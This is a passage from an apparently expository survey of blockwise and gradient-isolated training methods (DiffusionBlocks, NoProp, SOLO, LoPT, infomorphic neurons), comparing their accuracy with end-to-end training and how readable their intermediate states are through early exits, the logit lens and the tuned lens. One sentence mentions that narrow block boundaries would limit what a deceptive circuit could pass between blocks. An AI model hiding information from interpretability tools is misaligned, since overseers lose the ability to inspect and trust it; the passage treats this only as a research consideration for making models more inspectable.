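| 1 | 80 to 0.51 | 80 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.51 to 0.18 | 2.3 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.18 to 0.002 | 0.07 to 0.002 |

The middle block lowers the noise by a factor of less than three, and the first block by a factor of about 160. Equal steps in log σ would make every block lower the noise by the same factor, but the middle block would then cover about 85% of the noise levels that the recipe draws.

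Each training step picks one block, draws a noise level from that block's range, adds that much noise to a real target and updates only that block. The loss is the weighted squared error, or the usual classification loss when the target is a label or a word. DiffusionBlocks separates the blocks more completely than gradient isolation does, because a gradient-isolated block trains on its predecessor's output, while a block in DiffusionBlocks receives no other block's output until training is over and the blocks run in order.

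Blocks trained separately may fit together badly where their noise ranges meet, so Shing and Akiba extended each range slightly into the neighbouring ones. With the setting they later used for images, the second block trains on noise levels from about 0.17 to 0.53.

### Matching end-to-end training

Shing, Koyama and Akiba presented fuller experiments at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, they compared a twelve-layer vision transformer trained end to end with the same design split into three blocks. The end-to-end network reached 60.25% accuracy and the blockwise one 59.30%. Forward-Forward reached only 7.85% on the same test. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, a network split into two blocks reached 36.16% and the end-to-end network 35.32%.

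For image generation, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better. *DiffusionBlocks* reports these scores for a 24-layer diffusion transformer on ImageNet, without overlapping ranges:

| Number of blocks | Layers used at each denoising step | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end to end) | 24 | 12.09 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.90 |
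| 3 | 8 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 6 | 11.90 |
| 6 | 4 | 14.43 |

Networks divided into up to four blocks beat the undivided network, even though each step used far fewer layers. With overlapping ranges, the three-block score improved to 10.63. On CIFAR-10, two or three blocks did better than one, but four did worse. The score also depended on how the ranges were chosen. Three blocks scored 38.03 on CIFAR-10 with ranges of equal probability and 43.53 with ranges of equal width in log σ.

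The language results are good but harder to interpret. Shing and colleagues split a twelve-layer transformer into four blocks and trained each to recover the next word's embedding from a noisy copy, given the previous words without noise. They scored the generated text with MAUVE, which measures how closely it resembles human writing on a scale from 0 to 1. The blockwise model scored 0.71 on a set of news sentences, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary transformer, and 0.82 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 0.85. Some of the difference could come from sampling, because the ordinary transformer chose its words partly at random, while the blockwise one always took the most likely word at the end of its denoising steps. They also didn't report the usual measure of how well a language model predicts real text, because it is hard to compute for this kind of model.

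DiffusionBlocks reports a more direct measure for masked diffusion, where the noise blanks out characters instead of adding random numbers. A three-block model needed 1.45 bits per character, compared with 1.56 for the same design trained end to end. In another test, training Huginn, a model that applies the same few layers about 32 times, as a denoiser raised its MAUVE score from 0.49 to 0.70. Because Huginn reuses the same weights throughout, this result concerns the denoising loss and can't show whether separate blocks take on separate roles.

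The two vision transformers would make a good pair for interpretability tests because their accuracies are so close. However, they differ in their inputs as well as their gradients, since the blockwise version also receives a noisy label and the current noise level.

### NoProp and designed representations

Li, Teh and Pascanu (2025), in *NoProp*, arrived at a similar method for classification. Their main version has ten blocks. Each receives the picture and a noisy label, and learns to predict the clean label. In the finished network, the first block starts from pure noise, and block t computes

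z_t = a_t û_t(z_{t−1}, x) + b_t z_{t−1} + √c_t ε_t,

where û_t is the block's estimate of the label and the noise schedule fixes the numbers a_t, b_t and c_t. Unlike DiffusionBlocks, this version adds a little fresh noise, ε_t, at every step. Despite the method's name, backpropagation still runs inside each block.

Li and colleagues also trained the same chain of blocks end to end, without the fresh noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent. In the "prototype" versions, each class has a learned, image-sized embedding instead of a one-hot label.

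| Training and label | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end, one-hot | 99.46 | 79.92 | 45.85 |
| NoProp, one-hot | 99.47 | 79.25 | 45.93 |
| End to end, prototype | 99.44 | 79.58 | 47.80 |
| NoProp, prototype | 99.54 | 80.54 | 46.06 |

DiffusionBlocks and NoProp are nearly equal in accuracy, but both score far below the 93.9% that Sakamoto and Sato's end-to-end ResNet18 reached on CIFAR-10. Shing and colleagues applied DiffusionBlocks to NoProp's architecture and got 46.88% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

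In an ordinary network, each layer learns a representation that fits those of its neighbours, and researchers usually expect later layers to hold more abstract features. In NoProp, the user decides in advance that every intermediate state will be a noisy label. Li and colleagues therefore write that "we can argue that NoProp does not *learn* representations" but relies on representations the user has designed, and they ask whether deep learning needs representation learning at all.

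This is true of the states between blocks, although in the prototype version and another with 20-number embeddings, the label embeddings are learned along with the blocks. In those versions, the user designs the form of the state but not all of its content. The claim doesn't extend to the inside of a block, where convolutional layers still turn a picture into evidence about its class.

Kapš, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification*, tested these inner features on 112 time-series datasets, such as heart recordings. They averaged each convolutional feature over the whole recording, which removes information about when it occurred, and measured how much this changed the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the change for the same architecture trained with ordinary backpropagation.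 The result was +0.013 for NoProp, and −0.025 and −0.055 for two methods that train layers through fixed random connections. Kapš and colleagues take the two negative results as a sign of near-random features. Averaging affected NoProp's score about as much as it affected the score of the network trained by backpropagation, which suggests that NoProp's blocks learn useful features in much the usual way. The test can't show what those features mean.

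### What passes between the blocks

These methods do best on the decoding test. In NoProp with one-hot labels on CIFAR-10, the state between blocks is ten numbers, one for each class. Each block outputs ten probabilities, which are mixed with the old state and some noise to form the next state. An observer can therefore read the network's current prediction after any block without training a probe. Each of the ten numbers also has a known meaning, which is rare for a hidden state, but this isn't true of the neurons inside the block.

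The blocks also pass little information to each other. The CIFAR-100 vision transformer cuts each picture into 64 patches. Normally, every layer passes on 128 numbers for each patch and 128 for the whole picture, 8,320 in total. In the DiffusionBlocks version, each block passes on only the label's 128 numbers, and the next block starts again from the picture. If the first block detects whiskers, that information reaches the second block only through its effect on those 128 numbers.

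However, how narrow the state is depends on the target. In image generation, the state is an entire compressed image, which can hold far more information than a label. In masked diffusion, the state is text with blanks, which may be the easiest to inspect because anyone can read the characters the model has already filled in.

Training also doesn't teach the blocks to encode anything in the state besides an estimate of the target. In an end-to-end network, gradients train an early layer to produce any pattern that helps a later layer. A block in NoProp or DiffusionBlocks reduces its loss only by estimating the target more accurately, and the next block trains only on real targets with artificial noise added. An extra pattern in the state would make the first block's estimate worse, and the second block would not have been trained to use it. The narrow boundary would therefore also limit what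 a deceptive circuit could pass from one block to another.

This separation isn't perfect. In the versions of NoProp with learned label embeddings, all the blocks help train the same embeddings, so they influence one another indirectly. One-hot labels remove this link. A guess can also contain more information than its top choice, since 60% cat and 30% dog differs from 60% cat and 30% ship. In the finished network, a state also contains earlier blocks' mistakes, which don't look like the random noise used in training, and a block's loss doesn't specify how it responds to them.

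Comparing NoProp with its end-to-end counterpart is a good way to measure the effect of the gradients themselves, because the blocks in both versions have the same structure and must express their outputs as class weights. Without a local loss, an early block could use "30% ship" to signal something else to a later block, such as a blue background. Researchers could compare each block's class weights with the network's final answer in both versions to see whether local training makes the weights better reflect the block's best estimate of the class.

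### Does a block use what it receives?

A state that is easy to read may still have little influence on the answer. For one-hot labels, simple arithmetic suggests that this influence depends heavily on the noise level. Any two one-hot labels are 1.41 apart, so picking the nearer of two labels from the state alone would be wrong about 8% of the time at a noise level of 0.51, and about 0.004% of the time at 0.18.

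A third block that works at noise levels below 0.18 could therefore get almost every training example right by copying the label from the state, without using the picture. A first block that starts at a noise level of 80 gets practically no information from the state, so it has to work out the label from the picture. If the trained blocks follow this logic, the first largely determines the answer, the second resolves close cases, and the third removes the remaining noise. The third block would probably not correct a wrong answer that already looked settled. DiffusionBlocks uses learned label embeddings, so its exact figures would differ, but training should still push its blocks toward the same behaviour.

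Each block would then have a distinct role, though a less useful one than "removes a third of the noise" might suggest. Most of the recognition would happen in one block, and the later states would be readable mainly because they repeat its result. This is consistent with the time-series experiments of Kapš and colleagues, who found that adding NoProp blocks beyond the third brought only small gains.

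Each block could instead ignore the state and classify the picture afresh. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Diffusion Segmentation*, found evidence for this in a related setting, segmentation, where networks outline objects in an image, such as organs in a medical scan. Diffusion versions receive the scan and a noisy outline, and produce a clean outline. Yang, Zeng and Yang retrained twelve published methods with a useless state, either random noise or a noisy outline from a different scan, and measured whether the networks did worse.

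The result depended on how the outline was produced. Methods that could learn to predict the clean outline directly had no meaningful loss in any of 30 comparisons, and the largest average drop was 0.10 points on a 100-point measure of overlap. Other methods had to predict the noise and subtract it from the state to obtain the outline, and their performance fell substantially in all 40 comparisons. When the researchers changed five of the direct methods to obtain the outline from predicted noise instead, performance also dropped by a large amount in all 30 new comparisons.

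NoProp and the DiffusionBlocks classifier both predict the clean target directly, so they resemble the methods that could do without the noisy state. The comparison is limited, though, because an image usually determines an outline almost completely, whereas the classifiers got about half of CIFAR-100 wrong, which leaves more for a noisy label to add during training. The segmentation result also shows only that a retrained network can work without the state, not that the original network ignored it. The question hardly arises in image generation, where the noisy image is almost all the information the block has.

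The intervention test is unusually easy to run on these networks. In an ordinary network, editing a hidden state may produce one that never occurs naturally, a problem that Smooth InfoMax tried to fix with a penalty. Here, a researcher can make a suitable state by adding the right amount of noise to a chosen label, because every block was trained on such states. For example, a researcher could show the network a picture of a cat, replace the state before the third block with a noisy "dog" label, and see which answer comes out. An answer of "dog" would mean that the block mostly copies the label it receives, while "cat" would mean that it mostly uses the picture. Repeating this at each block boundary would show where the decision is made.

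### Noise ranges as roles

Sakana AI, the company behind DiffusionBlocks, says the method gives every block the explicit role of moving the state it receives slightly closer to the target. This is more specific than giving ten blocks the same classification loss. However, it only defines how far each block should move the state and leaves open which features the block detects to do this.

As noise increases, it hides an image's fine texture before its overall layout, because averaging over a large area cancels much of the noise but also blurs the details. The first block should therefore mainly determine the layout, and the last the texture. One-hot labels have no such order, since the label for "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "ship". Learned embeddings could create one by placing similar classes close together, in which case an early block might narrow the label to "animal" and a later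 one to "cat". An engineer would have to check this in the trained embeddings, because the noise schedule alone doesn't determine it.

Shing and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why a few blocks sometimes beat a single network. The blocks may specialise, and linking each one directly to the target may give it a better learning signal. FID scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure only the finished images. The overlap experiments hint at specialisation. In the first version of the paper, a four-block network on CIFAR-10 had an FID of 45.50 with no overlap, 41.39 with a moderate amount and 56.69 with twice that amount. Shing and Akiba think that too much overlap gave the blocks conflicting objectives, which would make sense if different noise levels require different computations. A more direct test would run each block outside its own range, or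 compare the features that two blocks extract from the same picture.

An ordinary diffusion transformer also passes a noisy image from one denoising step to the next, and its training sends no gradient between steps. Its intermediate states are as easy to look at as those of DiffusionBlocks, so isolated blocks aren't always what makes a state readable. Splitting the transformer into three blocks means that each step uses 8 layers instead of 24, and that each noise range has its own weights. A researcher then has less to examine at each step and can more easily assign a fault to a particular noise range. But there are now three sets of features to understand, and a feature found in one block may have no counterpart in the others.

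The four layers in each block of the vision transformer still train jointly on one loss, with gradients passing between them. As in any end-to-end network, they can spread a concept over many neurons or develop a code that only the next layer can use. Blocks with fewer layers would leave less room for this, but in the ImageNet tests, image quality had already fallen below the end-to-end level at four layers per block.

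## Language models pretrained in isolated blocks

DiffusionBlocks trains language models to remove noise, which makes them hard to compare with ordinary ones. Two studies from autumn 2026 instead trained every block on the ordinary task of predicting the next word. Anyone who keeps the auxiliary heads after training can read a next-word prediction partway through the network. How much this helps depends on how good the predictions are and whether they could also be read from an end-to-end network.

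### One prediction per block

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the local version, block k does this with its own head:

p_k = softmax(W_k φ_k(h_k)).

Here h_k is the block's hidden state, φ_k is the head's inner layers, and W_k is a readout with one row per token. Softmax turns the resulting scores into the probabilities p_k. The block's loss is −log p_k(next token), averaged over the text. The last block uses the model's real readout.

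With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A loss of 1.39 means a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities, so an extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by 10.5%.

Moon and colleagues trained models with about 125 million and 400 million parameters, each as a single block, two blocks or four. They trained every version of the smaller model on the same 2.7 billion tokens of text, and every version of the larger model on the same 7.5 billion. They also compared three kinds of head. The simplest had one feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. The second added a Transformer layer, which also uses information from earlier positions. The third was the same as the second, except that the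 first block's head predicted the next two tokens instead of one. The table shows the extra loss compared with end-to-end training, in nats, with the increase in perplexity in brackets.

| Model | Blocks | Feed-forward head | Transformer head | Two tokens ahead in block 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2 | 0.046 (4.7%) | 0.028 (2.8%) | 0.017 (1.7%) |
| 125M | 4 | 0.132 (14.1%) | 0.078 (8.1%) | 0.074 (7.7%) |
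| 400M | 2 | 0.041 (4.2%) | 0.032 (3.3%) | 0.027 (2.7%) |
| 400M | 4 | 0.112 (11.9%) | 0.075 (7.8%) | 0.062 (6.4%) |

The end-to-end models had perplexities of 16.0 and 11.2. In the worst case, local training raised perplexity from 16.0 to 18.2. Using four blocks instead of two more than doubled the gap in every column. The larger model had a smaller gap with four blocks, but with two blocks its gap was slightly larger for two of the three heads. Moon and colleagues trained each version only once and estimate that repeat runs differ by about 0.0025 nats, so most of these differences are real but the smallest are uncertain.

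The better heads also take a lot of computation to train. In the smaller model with four blocks, training a Transformer head takes more computation per token than training the three-layer block below it, mostly because of the readout to 32,000 tokens.

### Representation myopia

Moon and colleagues tracked the loss of each of the four blocks during training. The four curves almost coincided, whereas the loss should have fallen noticeably from one block to the next if the blocks had divided the work. The first block, with its head, predicted nearly as well as the whole stack. Transformer heads lowered all four curves without separating them, and the 400M model showed the same pattern.

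They call this representation myopia. Each block learns to predict the next token by itself and does little to prepare features that later blocks could use. The image classifiers with information collapse had a similar problem, but the evidence here is less direct. Nearly equal losses don't show whether a block has discarded information. A later block could also rearrange its input extensively and still predict equally well.

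As with Römer and Dickscheid's video networks, an observer could learn a lot from the early blocks but would struggle to say what the later ones were for.

### Asking for more than the next word

Training a block to predict two tokens ahead should make it keep information that is useful beyond the next token. In the 400M model with four blocks, applying this objective to only the first block reduced the gap from 0.075 to 0.062 nats, but applying it to all three auxiliary heads increased the gap to 0.086. The 125M model showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.078, 0.074 and 0.082 in the same order, although the improvement is close to the noise.

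Moon and colleagues suggest that the first block has many layers after it that can use broader information about what comes next, while near the output few layers remain and the harder second prediction competes with the main one. If this hypothesis is right, different blocks benefit from different losses. Image researchers reached a similar conclusion when they tuned how much each InfoPro block should reconstruct the image. Training only the first block to predict further ahead also gives it a slightly different task from the rest, but nobody has examined whether its features differ as a result.

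The InfoNCE loss from Greedy InfoMax, which trains a block to pick out its own later hidden state from among alternatives, worked much worse. At first, the alternatives came from the same text. Because a Transformer's hidden states contain information about position, the block could find the right one by its place in the sequence without representing what the text was about. The InfoNCE loss fell to about 0.28 nats, compared with 8.3 for random guessing, while the next-token loss stayed above 7.

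Moon and colleagues then took the alternatives from the same position in other texts and added the usual next-token loss. Using position alone, the block could now reduce the InfoNCE loss only to about 2.8 nats, but the loss fell to about 0.5. They concluded that the block was combining position with information that roughly identified the document. The two-block model was 0.154 nats worse than end-to-end training, a larger gap than any in the table.

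This is one of the clearest cases in which a block's role differs from its training objective. The block mostly tracked its position in the text and which document the text came from, but an engineer who looked only at the objective and the low loss would have concluded that it predicted the text's future content.

### One readout for every block

In *SOLO* (September 2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues changed a different part of the method. In most local training, every head learns its own readout. With 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, each readout has about 67 million weights, and each block can settle on its own way of arranging tokens in the hidden state. SOLO gives all the heads a read-only copy of the final readout, W:

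z_k = τ_k W̄ φ_k(h_k).

The scores z_k go through softmax as before. W̄ is the copy from the previous training step, and τ_k is a single trained number that sets the scale of the scores. Each block's loss trains the block, the head's inner layers and τ_k, but leaves W̄ unchanged. Only the final loss trains W.

The blocks remain gradient-isolated, but their learning now depends on what comes after them. As the final block changes W, the earlier blocks adapt to the new copy. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a backward channel. It carries what the end of the network has learned from past text, but not its error on the current text.

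They trained models with up to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, with two Transformer layers in each head. The table gives perplexity per word on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. A word can contain several tokens, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Moon and colleagues.

| Parameters | End to end | SOLO, 2 blocks | SOLO, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
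| 1.3B | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2B | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

With four blocks, the gap shrank from 11.2% in the smallest model to 6.1% in the largest. Average accuracy on six other language tests stayed within one percentage point of end-to-end training. With separate readouts, the 340M model's perplexity was 29.47 with two blocks and 31.79 with four, so sharing readouts helps but explains only part of the method's success.

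A further experiment, also relevant to interpretation, shows why sharing a readout helps. In a 40M model whose heads had no inner layers, Yin and colleagues gave each block the same final readout, rotated by a different fixed amount. Perplexity rose from 76.2 to 89.4, even though a block can make exactly the same predictions with a rotated readout by rotating its hidden state to match. Transformer layers are residual, so each block receives a hidden state arranged for the previous block's readout. Each block therefore had to rearrange that state to fit its own readout before it could add anything.

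Sharing the readout therefore removes much of a block's freedom to mix its hidden units. Each row of W defines a direction in the hidden state that raises one token's score, and with a simple head, that direction raises the same token's score after every block. A head with inner layers constrains the blocks less, because those layers can also transform the hidden state. Even with a simple head, each shared direction corresponds to a token and spreads over many neurons, so SOLO gives no reason to expect individual neurons to have single meanings.

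Sharing a readout also made the blocks' gradients more similar to those of end-to-end training. Similarity was 0.52 with separate readouts and 0.70 with a shared one, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. Yang and colleagues' theory of gradient reconciliation implied that local training would lose any special transparency if it imitated end-to-end training perfectly. SOLO partly closes the gap with end-to-end training while making intermediate predictions easier to read, so over this range, greater similarity to end-to-end training doesn't conflict with readability.

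### How well the early exits agree

If the heads remain attached, each one becomes an early exit, where the model can output a prediction without running the remaining layers. Yin and colleagues tested the exits of the 1.3B model that has four blocks of six layers. Each head adds two layers, so the first three exits are 8, 14 and 20 layers deep.

For comparison, they applied the logit lens to the end-to-end model's hidden states at the same depths. The table gives perplexity on 27 test prompts.

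| Depth in layers | SOLO | End-to-end model, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.4 | 1,347 |
| 14 | 28.4 | 290 |
| 20 | 29.0 | 45.9 |
| 24 (final output) | 27.8 | 19.5 |

The top token at SOLO's exits matched the end-to-end model's final top token 71–75% of the time, compared with 16–51% for the logit lens on the end-to-end model's own middle layers. This is the strongest interpretability result so far for locally trained language models, but the comparison is uneven in several ways.

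One of them lowers SOLO's score. SOLO's exits were compared with the final output of a different network, and two separately trained models would disagree on some tokens even at full depth. SOLO's exits therefore probably agree with its own final output more than 75% of the time.

The trained heads strongly favour SOLO in this comparison. Each SOLO exit has two Transformer layers trained on 15 billion tokens to produce a prediction at that point. The end-to-end model had no such heads, and nothing in its training encouraged its middle layers to produce outputs that suit the final readout. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of isolated blocks with the effect of trained heads.

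SOLO's final outputs were also worse than the end-to-end model's, with perplexity 9% higher on WikiText and 43% higher on these 27 prompts. SOLO's predictions on the prompts hardly improved between 8 and 24 layers, so its early and late outputs may agree partly because the later blocks contributed little. On WikiText, perplexity did fall at each later exit, from 28.2 to 24.8, 24.2 and finally 23.6, though most of the gain came by the second exit.

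Yin and colleagues also tested the 40M model without the heads. They applied each network's final readout directly to every block's output and compared the top token with the logit lens's top token for an end-to-end model at the same depth. The tokens matched about 60–75% of the time for SOLO, but only about 10–25% of the time before the last block for the network with separate readouts, even though its blocks were just as isolated. Isolation alone evidently doesn't put hidden states into a form the final readout can use.

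Sharing a readout doesn't always produce high agreement. When a new local model was trained with the frozen readout of a finished end-to-end model, agreement was as low as with separate readouts. It was high when the shared readout had been learned alongside isolated blocks. This test measures similarity to an end-to-end model's intermediate guesses, not to its final answer, so it is better evidence about SOLO's shared format than about how accurate the guesses are.

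### The tuned lens

The logit lens was already known to be a poor tool for many end-to-end models. It applies the readout without the updates that later layers would still add to the hidden state:

LogitLens(h) = W · Norm(h),

where Norm rescales the hidden state. This works only if the missing updates are small or average out to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that they often don't. In two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had received as input.

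Their tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

The vector b stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A converts the layer's representation into the format the readout uses. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only A and b, so that the lens's output matches the model's final probabilities rather than the true next token. This rewards the lens less for learning things the model hasn't learned.

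Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens used the same information as the model. They found the directions in a hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed them from the model. In one layer of a 410M-parameter model, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output generally had a larger effect on the model's too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. SOLO's exits haven't been tested this way.

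More recent figures give a rough idea of how much a trained reading tool would narrow SOLO's lead. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) measured how often the middle layers of Mistral 7B, an end-to-end model with 32 layers, gave the same top token as its final output. The trained heads were a normalisation step followed by a linear map, much like a tuned lens, but they learned to predict the true next token. The table gives agreement in percent.

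| Layer | Final readout, no training | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5 | 30.2 |
| 23 | 19.6 | 40.4 |
| 27 | 33.7 | 49.4 |

Training the head on about 8,000 tokens raised agreement more than fivefold at layer 15. With 866,000 tokens and more training steps, agreement rose to 35–53% across three models. That is still well below SOLO's 71–75%, but SOLO's heads were deeper and were trained on about 17,000 times as much text.

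*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports accuracy on the true next token for a twelve-layer model. Halfway through the model, the logit lens was right 8.6% of the time and the tuned lens 16.2%, while the final output was right 39.0% of the time. A better lens recovers some of what the middle layers contain, but the model still computes much of its prediction in later layers. This supports the view that SOLO's early blocks contain a more complete prediction than an ordinary model does at the same depth.

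The contrast may be growing as ordinary models improve. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared middle layers with the final output in several generations of models. Similarity to the final output rose early and gradually in Llama 2, but in Llama 3 and several Qwen models it stayed low for most of the network and rose sharply near the end. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, however, token probabilities resembled the final ones from early on, so end-to-end training doesn't always delay the prediction until the late layers.

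### End-to-end models with early exits

A more demanding baseline for SOLO is an end-to-end model that also has losses at its early exits. Its early layers learn to make predictions at those exits but also receive gradients from later losses. Comparing SOLO with this model separates the effect of isolating the blocks from the effect of where the losses are placed. Römer and Dickscheid's video experiments also lacked this control.

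*LayerSkip* (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 26 billion tokens, adding an early-exit loss, random skipping of layers during training, or both. Their early layers gave more accurate predictions than those of ordinary models trained on the same amount of text. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) obtained similar results with versions of Google's Gemma that run the same layers repeatedly. With suitable weights on the losses, intermediate predictions improved while the final predictions stayed about as good.

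In the Gemma experiments, giving each repetition some weights of its own let it specialise by depth, but the intermediate hidden states then seemed more useful for producing the final output than for making predictions directly. A network whose parts have more distinct roles may therefore be harder to interpret from its intermediate states.

Neither study reports agreement figures that can be compared with SOLO's, and Yin and colleagues compared their exits only with a plain end-to-end model. They could test the effect of isolation by training the same 24-layer network with the same heads and shared readout, but letting gradients cross the block boundaries. Early-exit models already show that a language model can have more readable early layers without isolated blocks, but it is still unknown whether isolation would make those layers even more readable.

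### What a block predicts and how

Suppose a SOLO exit predicts "Paris" as the next word after "The capital of France is". The first block could have retrieved a stored fact, copied "Paris" from earlier in the text, or relied on how often the words occur together. The exit's output would be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart would require changing the text or the hidden state.

Exits can still help researchers form hypotheses about what the blocks do. Yin and colleagues decoded one passage word by word and found that later exits changed only a few words, most often those that depended on an earlier mention. The later blocks may therefore help to connect distant parts of a text. One passage is too little to establish this, but an experimenter could test the idea by replacing the earlier mention with a different one.

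Researchers have already moved from reading to intervention in this way with end-to-end models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models. The top predictions at the first layer were mostly very common words such as "the", and later layers changed about 80% of those predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers were ranked highest by the middle layers, and the later layers selected among them.

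They checked this two-stage account by activation patching. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its hidden state with one from a task where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch happened at about the depth the lens had suggested. Layers therefore had different roles in a network trained with a single loss, and the evidence for those roles is stronger than any yet available for the roles of SOLO's blocks.

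A tool that is better for reading a model's hidden states isn't always better for choosing where to intervene. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested both lenses on Gemma-2-2B as guides to steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a hidden state to change the output. The layer chosen with the plain logit lens was the best or nearly the best for four of five kinds of task, compared with only one for the tuned lens. On analogies, steering at the layer chosen with the tuned lens had just 8% of the effect of steering at the best layer.

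The tuned lens can translate information into a form that the readout can use, but a direction added by the experimenter is not translated. SOLO's heads could mislead in the same way, since they have even more capacity to translate. The test without the heads is useful for this reason, because it applies the final readout directly to the hidden state. If SOLO's token directions mean the same thing after every block, adding the direction for "London" after the first block should make the final model more likely to output "London", but nobody has reported trying this.

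### Local losses after pretraining

A related method, LoPT, applies local learning to a model that has already been trained end to end. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Local Learning*, were concerned that narrow fine-tuning damages abilities the new data doesn't exercise. They cut the gradient at the model's midpoint. The second half learns the new task, while the first half learns to let a small head reconstruct the original token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer:

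loss = ‖g(h₁) − h₀‖²,

where h₀ is the embedding, h₁ is the hidden state at the midpoint and g is the head.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.7% on a set of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on general instructions lowered its score to 46.6% when done end-to-end, but raised it to 72.1% when done with LoPT. When the fine-tuning data was closer to the test problems, the two methods often scored nearly the same. LoPT also used 23–36% less memory than end-to-end fine-tuning.

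Shi and colleagues examined the models' internals only by measuring how much the weights had changed. With reinforcement learning, end-to-end training changed layers throughout the network, whereas LoPT concentrated the changes in the second half. Someone investigating the effects of fine-tuning would therefore know where to start. Freezing the first half confines all the changes to the second half, but it gave average test scores 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points lower than LoPT. With either method, the layers to be examined are still those of an ordinary pretrained model and are no easier to understand than before.

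They also tried replacing the reconstruction loss at the midpoint with next-token prediction, the task SOLO gives its blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics, the average score across seven tests fell from 70.7% to 51.5%. When they kept the reconstruction loss and added next-token prediction at a hundredth of its normal weight, the average was still lower, at 68.6%. The second half of a pretrained model has learned to use the hidden states that the first half produces, and it evidently works less well with states reshaped to predict the next token. SOLO avoids this conflict by training both sides of each boundary together from the beginning.

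## Infomorphic networks: an information goal for each neuron

A next-token loss specifies what a block should predict but not how its neurons should divide the task. Makkeh and colleagues instead give each neuron its own goal for where the information in its output should come from. No gradient passes between neurons, so each one is in effect a separate block. The researchers call these neurons infomorphic because they are shaped by the information they process.

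### What two inputs reveal about an output

The goals rely on partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. Mutual information measures how much each of two inputs reveals about an output, and how much they reveal together, but not how much of what they reveal is the same. PID splits the total into four parts. Some information is unique to input A, some is unique to input B, some is redundant (either input provides it), and some is synergistic (it appears only when both inputs are known). For an output Y, the parts satisfy

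I(Y;A) = unique to A + redundant,

I(Y;B) = unique to B + redundant,

I(Y;A,B) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic.

The standard example of synergy is XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If the inputs A and B are independent fair coin flips, knowing one of them still leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so neither input alone provides any information about it. Knowing both determines the output, so together they provide one bit. If no part of this information can be negative, the whole bit must be synergistic.

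Now suppose that A and B are copies of one coin flip and the output repeats it. Each input provides one bit about the output, but together they provide only one. The only solution without negative parts is one redundant bit.

In most cases the answer isn't so clear, because there are four unknowns and only three equations. Researchers have to add a definition, usually of redundancy, and they have proposed many. Infomorphic networks use the one that Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020) put forward in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, because training needs a gradient and earlier definitions didn't supply one. Redundancy is the average of

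log₂ [ p(y | A = a or B = b) / p(y) ],

where a, b and y are the values that actually occurred. It measures how much more likely the true output looks to someone who knows only that at least one input has its actual value.

With copied inputs, this knowledge raises the probability of the true output from 1/2 to 1, so redundancy is one bit. XOR gives negative redundancy. If both inputs are 1, the output is 0. Someone who knows only that "A is 1 or B is 1" has three equally likely cases left, and only one gives 0. The probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so redundancy is log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. The three equations then determine the other parts.

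| Example, in bits | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR, no negative parts allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, measure used in infomorphic networks | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral interpret negative values as misinformation, because the shared knowledge makes a wrong guess more likely. Other definitions avoid negative values but give up something else. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three basic principles of information theory, including the rule that information is never negative, can't all carry over to PID. Words like "unique" and "synergistic" in a neuron's goal therefore have technical meanings that don't always match their everyday ones, so the goals are a little harder to read than they look.

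### Writing a neuron's goal

An infomorphic neuron outputs +1 or −1, with a probability that depends on two kinds of input. The feedforward input, F, carries the data. The contextual input, C, guides learning and may be the correct label or the activity of other neurons. The neuron adds up each kind separately, using its own weights. Its goal is to maximise

G = γ₁ · redundant + γ₂ · unique to F + γ₃ · unique to C + γ₄ · synergistic + γ₅ · noise,

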